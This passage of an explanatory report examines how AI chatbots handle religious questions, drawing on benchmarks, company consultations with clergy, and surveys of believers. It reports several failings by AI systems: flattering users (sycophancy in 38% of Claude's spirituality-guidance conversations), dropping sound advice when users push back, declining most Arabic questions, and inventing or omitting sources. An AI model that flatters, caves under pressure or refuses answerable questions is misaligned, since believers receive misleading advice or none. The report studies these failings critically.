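He told Kalman that he wants "zero bias" on this test. The paper notes, more cautiously, that some differences may reflect facts, such as how much a religion demands or how open it is to newcomers. Rabbis, for instance, traditionally discourage converts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies and the psychological cost of leaving. Jehovah's Witnesses do shun members who leave, and someone about to join ought to know that. A fair model would raise equally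 serious concerns about every religion, but it might still encourage users toward some religions more than others. The study measures encouragement, so its results can show an imbalance but not whether the imbalance is unfair.

### When the model knows the user's faith

In the CEFE-AI studies, the models receive only the user's question. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) measures what changes when a model is given more information about the user. Waleed Kadous, who built the Muslim assistant Ansari, had already worked with Benjamin Olsen on *JaleesBench* (2026), a similar test for Sunni Islam alone. *FaithfulBench* has 555 scenarios covering seven religious traditions and, for comparison, secular philosophy.

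In each scenario a user describes a real decision, receives advice from one of five models, and then argues back. Two models score the advice from −1 to +1 against the texts of the user's tradition. Some conversations do not state the user's faith, some state it in one line, and others add a one-page guide to counselling someone of that faith.

Models did worst with Catholics and Sunni Muslims, whose traditions have the most rules about what is forbidden or required. When nobody had stated the user's faith, the average score for these two groups after the argument was −0.03. One line stating the user's faith raised it to +0.40, and the guide raised it to +0.71. For Buddhists, Taoists and users in the secular scenarios, the starting score was +0.45. So the models had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it unless told the user's faith.

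Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and concluded that models tend to respond as a secular counsellor would, treating guilt as a feeling to relieve, vows as open to renegotiation and religious law as one option among several. One user had a weekly work meeting that clashed with Friday prayers, and had decided to pray alone instead. The model Inkling correctly explained that Muslims have to pray together on Fridays, but both graders marked it down for adding, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable".

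Egypt's Grand Mufti might have graded Inkling's answer less harshly. In his view, a chatbot may explain that Friday prayer is an obligation, but a mufti should decide whether the employee has a valid excuse. Inkling went wrong by leaving that decision to the employee alone, when it could have stated the rule and referred him to a mufti.

The benchmark's standard is more debatable when users change their minds. In one scenario, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a father who is dying of cancer, and the family favours assisted death. With the user identified as Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra explained why the Church rejects assisted death, described hospice care and suggested calling a priest. The user then asked it to set the faith aside. It wrote that the father's own choice "carries very great weight" in secular ethics, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

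Kadous and colleagues judge advice by the tradition's texts, not the user's own version of them, so they count the reversal as a failure. A confessor might agree, but a practising Catholic may also want to know how secular ethicists would see the case, if only to talk to siblings who no longer believe. If a model refused to explain this, it would be treating her faith as a restriction on what she may learn. It could answer her and still remind her of what she had said about her own beliefs.

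Two AI models did all the grading of the conversations. One, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also among the models tested, and the other comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 5 did best. However, the two graders agreed closely and ranked the five models in nearly the same order. Experts have reviewed only a sample of ten Muslim, ten Jewish and ten Catholic scenarios.

The effect of a single line partly supports the companies' current approach, in which a model gives religious advice once the user mentions a religion. But believers have to know to mention it, and when users argued with the good first answers that followed the single line, the models partly backed down about one time in six.

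### Meetings with AI companies

CEFE-AI (2026) lists outreach to AI companies among its activities and promises not to use its results as a "gotcha". Wingate said the consortium was waiting until its studies were polished to take them to the companies, but had given Anthropic some feedback on Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have. He would eventually like to offer a stamp of approval for models that handle religion well.

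Anthropic has published the most about its contacts with religious groups. In a May 2026 post, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company says it has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, without naming them. It had earlier sought comments on Claude's constitution from people in various fields and traditions. It also consulted Christians privately, and a New York Times extract in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* describes it working with a Catholic priest on Claude's moral and spiritual development. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and hopes to learn how good character forms.

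Its one concrete example came from scholars of neuroscience and character formation, who discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, but Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause caused the improvement. The experiment concerned Claude's own conduct, so it is not evidence that Claude gives believers better advice.

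These meetings covered more than religious advice. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes one that Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended. Anthropic staff explained how their models work, and the guests discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with chatbots. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the staff took religion. Heinzekehr's *Notre Dame faculty member appointed consultant to USCCB task force* reports that in October the American Catholic bishops made her one of three lay consultants to their new task force on AI. The bishops hope to contribute to the "moral foundation" of AI models, according to EWTN News' *U.S. bishops launch task force to promote human dignity* (2026).

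The most public contact came on 25 May 2026, when Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*. Fortune (2026) described him as a self-declared atheist. In his remarks, published by Anthropic (2026), he said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so he asked for critics whom those pressures could not sway. He also said that what character a model should have is a question for religion, philosophy and the humanities as much as for computer science.

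*Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious leaders, and that campaigners for AI regulation were sceptical. According to ABC News, Google, Meta and Amazon have sent representatives to the Vatican, and Microsoft has courted religious groups energetically. None of these companies appears to have published as full an account of its religious consultations as Anthropic has, so outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings changed any model.

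### Who decides what counts as moral

In the encyclical that Olah helped to present, Leo XIV warns about this kind of work, writing in paragraph 107 that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality. He adds that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money and expertise, as quoted in Interaksyon's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He also calls for shared standards of social justice and, according to Commbox, for clear responsibility at every stage of development, independent oversight and adequate laws.

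By this standard, inviting clergy to a company's offices does not solve the problem, even if their advice is good. Anthropic decides whom to invite, which suggestions to adopt and when to drop them. Olah's admission about commercial pressure is a reason to worry about that control. OSV News contrasted his description of the industry with what the pope had asked of it.

Paragraph 107 is awkward for religious groups too. CEFE-AI's benchmark is more open than a private meeting, because the researchers have published how they chose and scored the questions. But of its 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, 15 from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources combined, and the rest from ChatGPT users. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist institution belongs to the consortium, a small group of American universities that has decided how to test models used all over the world. The B. H. Roberts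 Foundation, named after a Latter-day Saint leader, helped pay for the study and employs one of the researchers.

Consulting more religions would help with this, but a company would still have to decide what to do when they disagree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Muslims, Jews and most Protestants permit at least some divorced people to remarry. The Catholic Church forbids this while the first spouse is alive, unless it has found that the marriage was never valid or has dissolved it. A chatbot that followed the average would probably tell a divorced Catholic that she may remarry, which is wrong by her Church's standards.

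Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the search for shared principles also distorts what religion is. He told the Associated Press that treating a religion as a "rule book" suits scriptural religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Many Japanese families, for example, visit their ancestors' graves every August without holding any doctrine that a company could turn into a principle. If Keane is right, a company could consult fifteen traditions and still learn mainly from those that resemble a code of ethics.

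### The secular objection

A non-believer can object that religious groups should have no special influence over a tool that everyone uses. *AIs don't like religion*, a sceptical news report on the CEFE-AI studies, criticises the researchers for wanting creation stories considered in answer to a question about the age of the universe. GPT-5.4 had answered about 13.8 billion years. The criticism is fair, because the question was not about Genesis, and a model that brought it up unprompted would suggest that the science was in doubt.

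The objection is harder to defend for questions about guilt or marriage, because advice on them always depends on a view of how to live. Telling a man to set boundaries with a difficult mother reflects a different view than telling him he owes her patience. Wingate and colleagues argue that secularism is therefore not necessarily neutral, and Kadous and colleagues found much the same in the models' advice. But this does not show that religious advice would be a fairer default for people who are not religious.

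Kalman is sympathetic to the project and co-wrote *FaithfulBench*, but he raises a related worry. He thinks CEFE-AI treats religion as a special interest that wants better treatment, whereas the pope's encyclical tried to speak for everyone. Wingate partly concedes the point, saying he imagines the companies also hear from Portugal and Coca-Cola about how the models portray them.

Unrequested religious advice can also do harm. A chatbot may tell a gay teenager to talk to his pastor with no information about how the pastor will respond, and a woman abused by a priest may end the conversation if a chatbot suggests confession. Chatbots could avoid most of this harm by first asking whether the user wants advice from a particular religious or philosophical tradition. An atheist could quickly decline, and the *FaithfulBench* results suggest that the advice would be much better for a Catholic or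 a Muslim who said yes.

Asking users about their religion creates a risk, because the company then has a record of it. The record matters little for a Baptist in Alabama, but it could endanger a Baháʼí in Iran or someone who has secretly left Islam if the authorities obtained it. A chatbot that asks should therefore let users limit their answer to one conversation, and should save it only if they agree.

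## How accurate AI answers to religious questions are

Nazir Ayyad ruled against relying on AI for a fatwa because no program "until now" matched a trained mufti, and Hershel Schachter thought a perfect program might give a valid psak. For both men, better models would weaken the objection to AI rulings. Researchers have tested models on Islam far more than on any other religion, and recent scores are high. The meaning of those scores depends on which questions were asked and how the answer "I don't know" was marked.

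### Recent scores in Islamic studies

*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the recent tests, with 3,465 Arabic questions from 35 respected works on law, hadith, theology, Sufism and other fields. Some questions offer four options, some include a passage to read, and some have neither. The researchers tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89% and GPT-5.1 83%. The two models scored 80% and 68% on the questions without options or a passage, which are closest to what a believer types.

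Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the same questions from memory and scored 75%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90%. On the 42 open questions, Gemini scored 77% and the professors 75%, a difference of about one question. The professors did worst, at 63%, on questions that supplied the passage. They surely understood it, so they probably lost marks for brief answers that left out something the answer key required. They were also answering outside their specialities and could not consult books, as a mufti can. The results show that a good model remembers about as much as a well-read professor, but not that it would outperform a mufti who can consult his library.

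Before the final scoring, the experts also rechecked 462 questions and corrected 112. Some were rechecked because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had both done badly on them. Choosing questions this way finds mistakes in the answer key that hurt those two models but tends to miss mistakes that helped them. The effect is probably small, since the corrections affected only 3% of the questions.

A larger limitation for believers is that all six books on practical law belong to the Shafi'i school, so the test cannot show whether a model confuses one school's rulings with another's.

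### The mistakes models make

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 718 questions from 38 legal texts, covering seven schools of Islamic law, including the Twelver Shia. GPT-5 did best, with 68% of its answers fully correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66%.

These averages give equal weight to 13 kinds of task, one of which has only five questions. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. But that figure overstates its accuracy, because more than a third of the questions ask only whether a certain book discusses a certain concept. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the test, got 98% of those right, presumably because the answer is nearly always yes.

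In the test by Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling 78% of the time, but correctly listed the conditions a jurist had set for a contract only 47% of the time. The models reasoned about principles fairly well but were poor at storing exact wording, whereas Netanel Wiederblank had argued that AI can store and extrapolate but cannot truly create. The models were not allowed to look anything up, although many questions concern a particular page of a book.

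One question concerned the salam contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. Llama 4 Maverick was asked to list the eight things that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to state. He required only six: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the delivery date, and the amount of the price. The model listed eight. It got the first five right but left out the amount of the price and added three others, such as the seller's ability to deliver. A trader who followed the list might draw up an invalid contract.

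Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with false assumptions like this one, which test part of the vigilance that Ibn al-Salah required of a mufti. Better models clearly accept fewer of these assumptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four, GPT-5 accepted nine, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44.

**Invented and missing sources.** Elmahjub and colleagues report that 21% of GPT-5's answers contained hallucination, their term for made-up content. But they count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the figure is a poor measure of how often GPT-5 invents a text. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier finding that some models, mostly open ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers. Missing sources may now be a more common fault. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic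 Research* (2026) found that chatbots often wrote "The Prophet said" or "Scholars have said" without naming a collection or a scholar, which leaves the reader nothing to check. They did this much more often than they invented anything.

Misquotation of the Quran should be the easiest of these faults to correct, because the text is fixed and a program can compare a quotation with it letter by letter. Current models also read it carefully. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) had AI agents look for errors in Quran recitations, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5 reported a mistake in any of the 233 segments that reviewers had found clean. Misquoted hadiths are harder to correct, since there are many collections, the wording varies between them, and scholars disagree about which reports are authentic.

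The Sunni schools of law disagree on some questions, and AI models can mix up their rulings. For example, Abu Hanifa and Malik held that the law does not provide for a funeral prayer when the body is elsewhere, because the Prophet's prayer for the king of Abyssinia was a privilege unique to him. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it does. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, asked 120 questions of this kind for each of the four schools, in English and Arabic. In English, GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer 56% of the time for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki. The researchers suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are out of date, but a newer model trained on the same web could have a milder version of the same bias.

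If a user names no school, a model may pick one without telling her. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions to detect this. Each asks for "the ruling" on a topic and offers four answers, each correct for a different school, so a model's choices show which school it favours.

Inheritance gives the clearest examples of errors from applying a general rule to a special case. If a man leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents, the usual shares are an eighth for the wife, two thirds for the daughters together, and a sixth for each parent. These add up to 27/24 of his estate. Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, so the wife gets 3/27, or a ninth. A model that applies only the general rule will give her share as an eighth, which is wrong under Sunni law. Twelver Shia jurists take the whole shortfall from the daughters instead, so a Shia widow gets the full eighth.

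Language models have become good at calculating Islamic inheritance shares. In a 2025 contest with multiple-choice questions, the best large model tested in *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues, 2025) scored 87.6%. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports a score of 92.7% from letting three models vote. A model can pick the right option through faulty reasoning, so the 2026 contest also scored the steps, such as working out which relatives inherit and which relatives other heirs exclude from inheriting. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.935 out of 1. Its developers used a rule-based calculator to produce many solved inheritance cases, and the system looked up the most similar ones before a language model wrote its answer.

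The accuracy of AI answers can depend on the language of the question. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 46% of Atif and colleagues' questions in English but only 28% in Arabic, although the researchers first wrote them in Arabic. All six models in that study did worse in Arabic. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) later found the reverse for ALLaM-7B, a small Saudi model, which scored 43% in Arabic and 33% in English. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on open Arabic questions in a test by Gaben and colleagues, which suggests that the strongest models are no longer weak in Arabic. The researchers did not ask the same questions in English, so a smaller gap may remain.

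### How to score "I don't know"

Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. Most tests give no credit for declining to answer. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 40. The first has the higher accuracy, but a believer would be much safer with the second because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

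A test can correct for this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, the first chatbot scores 20 and the second 50. The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *p* points, and the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, then answering earns *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average. Declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a 1-point penalty, it should answer only when *c* is above 50%, and with a 9-point penalty, only when *c* is above 90%. No single penalty suits all religious questions, because a wrong date for a medieval jurist does little harm, while a wrong answer about whether a couple are still married can do a great deal.

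Atif and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, and added that the model would otherwise go to jail. The results are now dated and come from only 48 questions in each language, but they show that models can fail either by answering wrongly or by declining too often. GPT-4o answered every English question and got about 45% of them wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got hardly any wrong, which is safe but of little use to someone who needs an answer. Given the same instruction in English, Gemini declined only 20% and got 40% wrong, so its caution in Arabic probably did not reflect a consistent ability to recognize its limits.

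Newer models have answered more questions correctly but have not become much more likely to decline to answer. The table gives the results Elmahjub and colleagues got when they gave each model a few worked examples beforehand.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 18.6% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
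| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 21.6% | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4 | 61.7% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7% | 27.6% | 38.4% | 1.3% |

GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer wrong ones because it declined a little more often. If each wrong answer lost 2 points, Claude would score higher than GPT-5. Elmahjub and colleagues call declining "relatively positive behavior", but they rank the models by correct answers, so declining does not improve a model's rank. Unlike Atif and colleagues, they also did not tell the models that "I don't know" would be welcome. GPT-OSS-120B answered nearly every question and was wrong more often than right.

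A model could instead answer and state how sure it is. Gaben and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each open answer. GPT-5.1 was usually more confident on the questions it answered better, but its average confidence was about 25 points higher than its average score. A believer who read "90% sure" would need to know that the figure was probably too high.

### Whether a religious library helps

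Dar al-Ifta and Longbeard, the maker of Magisterium AI, want believers to use AI systems that answer from approved texts. Researchers have compared such systems with general-purpose models in two ways, and the results seem to conflict.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the same models with and without access to Quranic verses. They wrote 3,810 questions with one short correct answer each, and marked every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Fanar-2-27B, the Qatari model, got 49% right on its own and 52% when a program first fetched the five Quranic verses most similar to the question. When the model could search for itself, read verses and search again, it got 57%. The gains were larger for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller Chinese model. After extra training on Islamic texts, it scored 31%, which rose to 39% with the five verses and 49% with its own searches. Those searches increased its time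 per answer from half a second to about three and a half seconds.

One question was when the time for the dawn prayer begins. It begins at true dawn, when the first light spreads along the horizon. Given the five verses, Qwen3-4B replied that it begins at dawn, "i.e., sunrise time", but the time for the prayer ends at sunrise. The daily fast also starts at true dawn, so a Muslim who believed the chatbot in Ramadan could eat for an hour or more after the fast had begun. When the model ran its own search, it found the verse about eating until dawn becomes distinct from the night, and answered correctly.

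Gaben and colleagues instead compared finished products. Fanar-Sadiq, which answers from Islamic texts, and another retrieval system each scored about 75%, well below Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant passage, the two retrieval systems scored about 80%, against more than 92% for the two general-purpose models. Access to searchable texts therefore helps a given model, but a weaker model with that access can still do worse than a stronger one without it. Gaben and colleagues did not test the obvious combination, a leading model that can search a good collection of texts.

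Even that combination depends on which texts the system can search. Bhatia and colleagues gave their models only the Quran, and many rules of Islamic law come from hadiths or from jurists. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), by Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, describes a fuller design that sends each question to a specialised part, which may look up a verse and check the quotation against the standard text, or search legal works and cite them. For inheritance and zakat, the annual alms, an ordinary calculator does the sum and allows for differences between the Sunni schools. It will reliably reduce a widow's share from an eighth to a ninth when the rules require it. But someone still has to enter the relatives, and the answer will be wrong if the family forgets to mention a grandmother.

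### Christian and Jewish questions

Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested 14 models on 120 situations a Christian might describe. The situations ranged from questions of doctrine to emergencies, such as a wife who feels unsafe at home and says her church teaches her to submit. Three other models marked the answers out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each scored 92 with no special instructions, and the average was 87.

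Chao then told the models to cite sources only when they could support them and to recommend human help in cases of abuse, danger or severe distress. Every model improved, and the average score for sending people to the right kind of help rose from 86 to 97. Scores also changed less when Chao reworded a question, added pressure or changed the point of view. Telling the models to compare Christian viewpoints backfired, as they made false claims about sources 54 times in 2,198 answers, more often than any other recorded error. Covering every church's view fairly requires more citations, which gives a model more chances to get one wrong.

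No minister or theologian had checked the scores. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different churches, and the scores it gave averaged nine points lower than those of the three judges. This suggests that the judges scored generously, though the scores a model gives when playing a Baptist are weak evidence of what a Baptist would say.

Errors are also harder to define here than in an inheritance calculation. In one situation, a user asks whether Christians may think of the Father, Son and Spirit as three separate gods because that is easier to explain. By Chao's standard, the answer should say that historic Christianity teaches one God in three persons, and it fails if it treats this as optional. Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants would agree, but Latter-day Saints, who call themselves Christians and regard the three as distinct beings, would not. Chao acknowledges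 that the benchmark has a Protestant design, although it marks answers to Catholic and Orthodox users by their own churches' teaching.

The closest thing to a test of Catholic teaching is the 76 Catholic scenarios in FaithfulBench, each of which Kadous and colleagues tied to a numbered paragraph of the Catechism. But the benchmark scores a model's advice rather than its knowledge, so a model could recite the paragraph perfectly and still fail. Ang's comparison of Catholic chatbots used only three questions.

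No comparable public test of AI answers about halakha appears to exist. Rabbis base their arguments about AI's reliability on individual cases, such as Broyde's experiment with the priestly blessing and the passage that Yitzi Genack couldn't find in Feinstein's rulings. Those cases show that models made mistakes, but not how often they make them now.

### Whether the answer fits the asker

Researchers need an answer key to score a chatbot, so they leave out questions whose answer depends on the person. Gaben and colleagues worded each question precisely, naming the book or school where necessary, so that scholarly disagreement would not affect the scoring. Bhatia and colleagues used only questions with a single answer. Atif and colleagues tested the settled positions of the schools rather than fatwas, because a fatwa depends more on its context. These decisions are sensible, but the resulting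 scores measure knowledge of the law. They provide evidence that a chatbot can inform people, which Ayyad already allows, but little evidence about the uses he forbids.

Atif and colleagues sometimes gave only partial credit to answers that added relevant information the question had not asked for, although they note that muftis also add such information.

Researchers could test part of what is missing by asking a chatbot whether a fasting husband may embrace his wife, as in the hadith, and awarding the mark only if it asks how old he is. They could do the same with the case of the wife whose husband shouted a divorce, giving a mark for each fact that a mufti would ask about. These tests would reward a model for asking for facts it lacks, which matters more to the wife than whether it can list the conditions of a salam contract.

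But testers can only award marks for facts they thought to include. Chao also points out that the benchmark measures what models write, not how it affects readers. An examiner using an answer key would have marked Ibn Abbas wrong for telling the angry man that a killer cannot repent.

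## Who consults AI on faith and morals, and what it does to them

Even a chatbot that calculates every inheritance correctly could harm believers. Pope Leo XIV fears that people who confide in a program will stop wanting human company, and others fear that they will stop thinking for themselves. Surveys and experiments can test both fears, but so far researchers know much more about who consults chatbots than about how it affects them.

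### How many believers ask

The most detailed figures come from Barna, an American company that surveys Christians. It polled 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 48% of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of pastors. According to another Barna article on the same surveys, about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month.

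Barna also found that 30% of all adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. An atheist who trusts neither could agree, so the answers of practising Christians matter more. Of these, 34% agreed, 60% disagreed, and 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture. Barna worked with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and the survey's online sample leaves out the people least likely to use a chatbot.

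Practising Christians use AI more than other Americans for everything, according to a Barna survey, and spiritual questions come near the bottom of their list. Spirituality accounts for less than 5% of the conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance, according to a summary of an Anthropic study by the Indian news site ThePrint. The two findings are compatible because Barna counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. A woman who asks for forty recipes and one psalm in a month is a spiritual user in Barna's survey, but only one of her forty-one conversations is spiritual.

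The users are a varied group. DeRose (2026) interviewed a conservative Christian in Texas, a Jewish man from California and a practitioner of witchcraft in Virginia for *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

The magazine U.S. Catholic surveyed its readers about AI after publishing an essay on the subject. *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. While 16% would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, 63% strongly disagreed that they would. The respondents were readers of one magazine who chose to answer, so the figures are weak evidence about American Catholics in general.

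Good figures for other countries and other faiths are scarce. Reporters have found Hindus in India who consult chatbots in place of gurus, but their reports don't show how common this is.

### Why religious people ask more often

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (April 2026), a study by Zheng, Law and colleagues at Boston College and two other American universities, found that religious people tend to seek moral advice from AI rather than avoid it. The psychologists surveyed 348 American adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They registered their hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

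Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (at least once a day). They also reported how religious they were and how often they prayed and attended services. The first three rows of the table show how these answers are related. The third row adjusts for age, education, income, social status and politics.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
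| Correlation of AI advice-seeking with how religious people called themselves | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of AI advice-seeking with prayer and attendance | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rise in AI advice-seeking for each extra point of prayer and attendance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the link explained by seeking advice from many sources | 72% | 45% |
| Share explained by seeing AI as a moral authority | 21% | 23% |
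| Share left over | 8% | 30% |

The correlation of 0.33 is modest, with prayer and attendance accounting for about a tenth of the differences between people in how often they ask a chatbot for moral advice (0.33 squared is 0.11). Someone who prays and attends services daily would be expected to score about 1.8 points higher on the seven-point scale than someone who never does either.

The lower rows, which come from dividing the paper's published coefficients, help explain the link. Participants also said how often they took moral advice from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. Religious people consulted these more often too, and this accounted for most of the link in the first study and nearly half in the second. So religious people ask chatbots more mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. A smaller part of the link comes from their being more willing to regard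 chatbots as trusted authorities on morals.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether believers ask chatbots because they defer to authority or tend to see machines as human. Neither tendency made a measurable difference after they accounted for the other explanations. The result for deference counts against the idea that people used to obeying clergy will transfer their obedience to a chatbot.

One of the paper's co-writers, DeSteno (2026), draws a more alarming conclusion in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, an opinion piece for The Washington Post. He argues that AI threatens the authority of religious bodies, and adds that the pattern held after adjusting for people's tendency to seek moral advice from any source. The paper's tables only partly support this second claim. After that adjustment, the effect of prayer and attendance fell from 0.32 to 0.06 in the first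 study, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and from 0.36 to 0.12 in the second.

The paper concludes that believers consult AI alongside other advisers, not instead of them. In the second study, the link between religious practice and asking AI was stronger among people who had more advisers to turn to. If chatbots were replacing missing advisers, one would expect the link to be stronger among people with fewer advisers. But the result did not hold when the researchers measured religiosity by people's own descriptions of themselves, so it needs to be replicated.

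The studies also rely entirely on self-reported answers, and most of the key questions use the same seven-point frequency scale. A participant who tends to tick high numbers would therefore appear devout, fond of advice and keen on chatbots. Zheng and colleagues think embarrassment would have the opposite effect, since devout people may hide their use of AI. Each survey took place at a single point in time, so the studies cannot show whether religion leads people to ask AI or some third trait leads to both.

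Each study included about 200 Christians but only four Muslims and four Jews. The results therefore compare American Christians with nonreligious Americans, and offer almost no evidence about people who rely on a mufti or a rabbi for rulings. The researchers also did not ask whether people followed the advice, or what happened if they did.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the harm with the most direct evidence. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept one per user (about 639,000). It used automated checks to find the conversations in which people wanted personal guidance and to look for sycophancy, based on whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality,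 according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

The 38% figure is alarming, but tarot and astrology seem to explain much of it. ThePrint reports that when users asked for a reading, Claude sometimes acted as a fortune teller and predicted what they hoped for. Some users presumably treat a tarot reading as a game. A Catholic who asks whether she has to forgive her sister is asking for moral guidance, and the published figure does not show how often Claude flattered people like her.

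Anthropic in effect told ThePrint's readers that it had put relationships first because people ask about them three times as often. It made new training data for relationship guidance, and the sycophancy rate on that subject halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement also spread to other subjects. So flattery depends partly on developers' choices, and they can reduce it. *FaithfulBench* suggests that some remains, since the models it tested sometimes abandoned good religious advice when users argued.

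Commercial pressure works against this. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar that companies want people to enjoy a chatbot so that they keep using it (*Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*). A mufti or a pastor may also want to be liked, but a pastor who tells everyone in the congregation that they are right will soon have to deal with members who disagree with each other.

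### Dependence and isolation

*As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* (Barone, National Catholic Reporter, September 2026) covers a new report on people who consult AI about grief, morality and spirituality, along with experts' warnings of emotional dependency. The best recent figures on dependence are for AI users in general. In a May 2026 Elon University survey of American adults, 39% of those who use language models said they were growing too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reports that 22% had felt manipulated. Most users were still positive about their experience, and some said AI had given them better advice than family or friends.

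This kind of dependence is a bigger problem for Latter-day Saints, who are supposed to work out an answer themselves, than for Muslims, who may leave a ruling to a mufti. For Muslims, the danger is relying on the wrong adviser.

Isolation is harder to measure. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon unit behind the survey, also questioned 1,000 people who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and found that some preferred it to dealing with people. One respondent in *From the 2026 survey* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) discussed "spiritual ideas" with AI that they "probably wouldn't share with a person". Leo would see this as a lost chance of friendship. But the chatbot has not replaced anyone if the respondent would otherwise have told nobody.

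People's own judgement of AI advice is a poor guide to its quality. In an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, more than half of British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice said it was more helpful than friends or family, Christian Daily International reported in *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Some of them probably got better advice, but others may have preferred advice that agreed with them.

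A 2025 experiment comes closer to measuring the effect. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. At the end, those who used it most reported more loneliness, more dependence on it and less contact with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether the chatbot spoke aloud, not the amount of use, so something else about the heavy users may explain the result. The study was also not about religion.

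### Delusions and private religions

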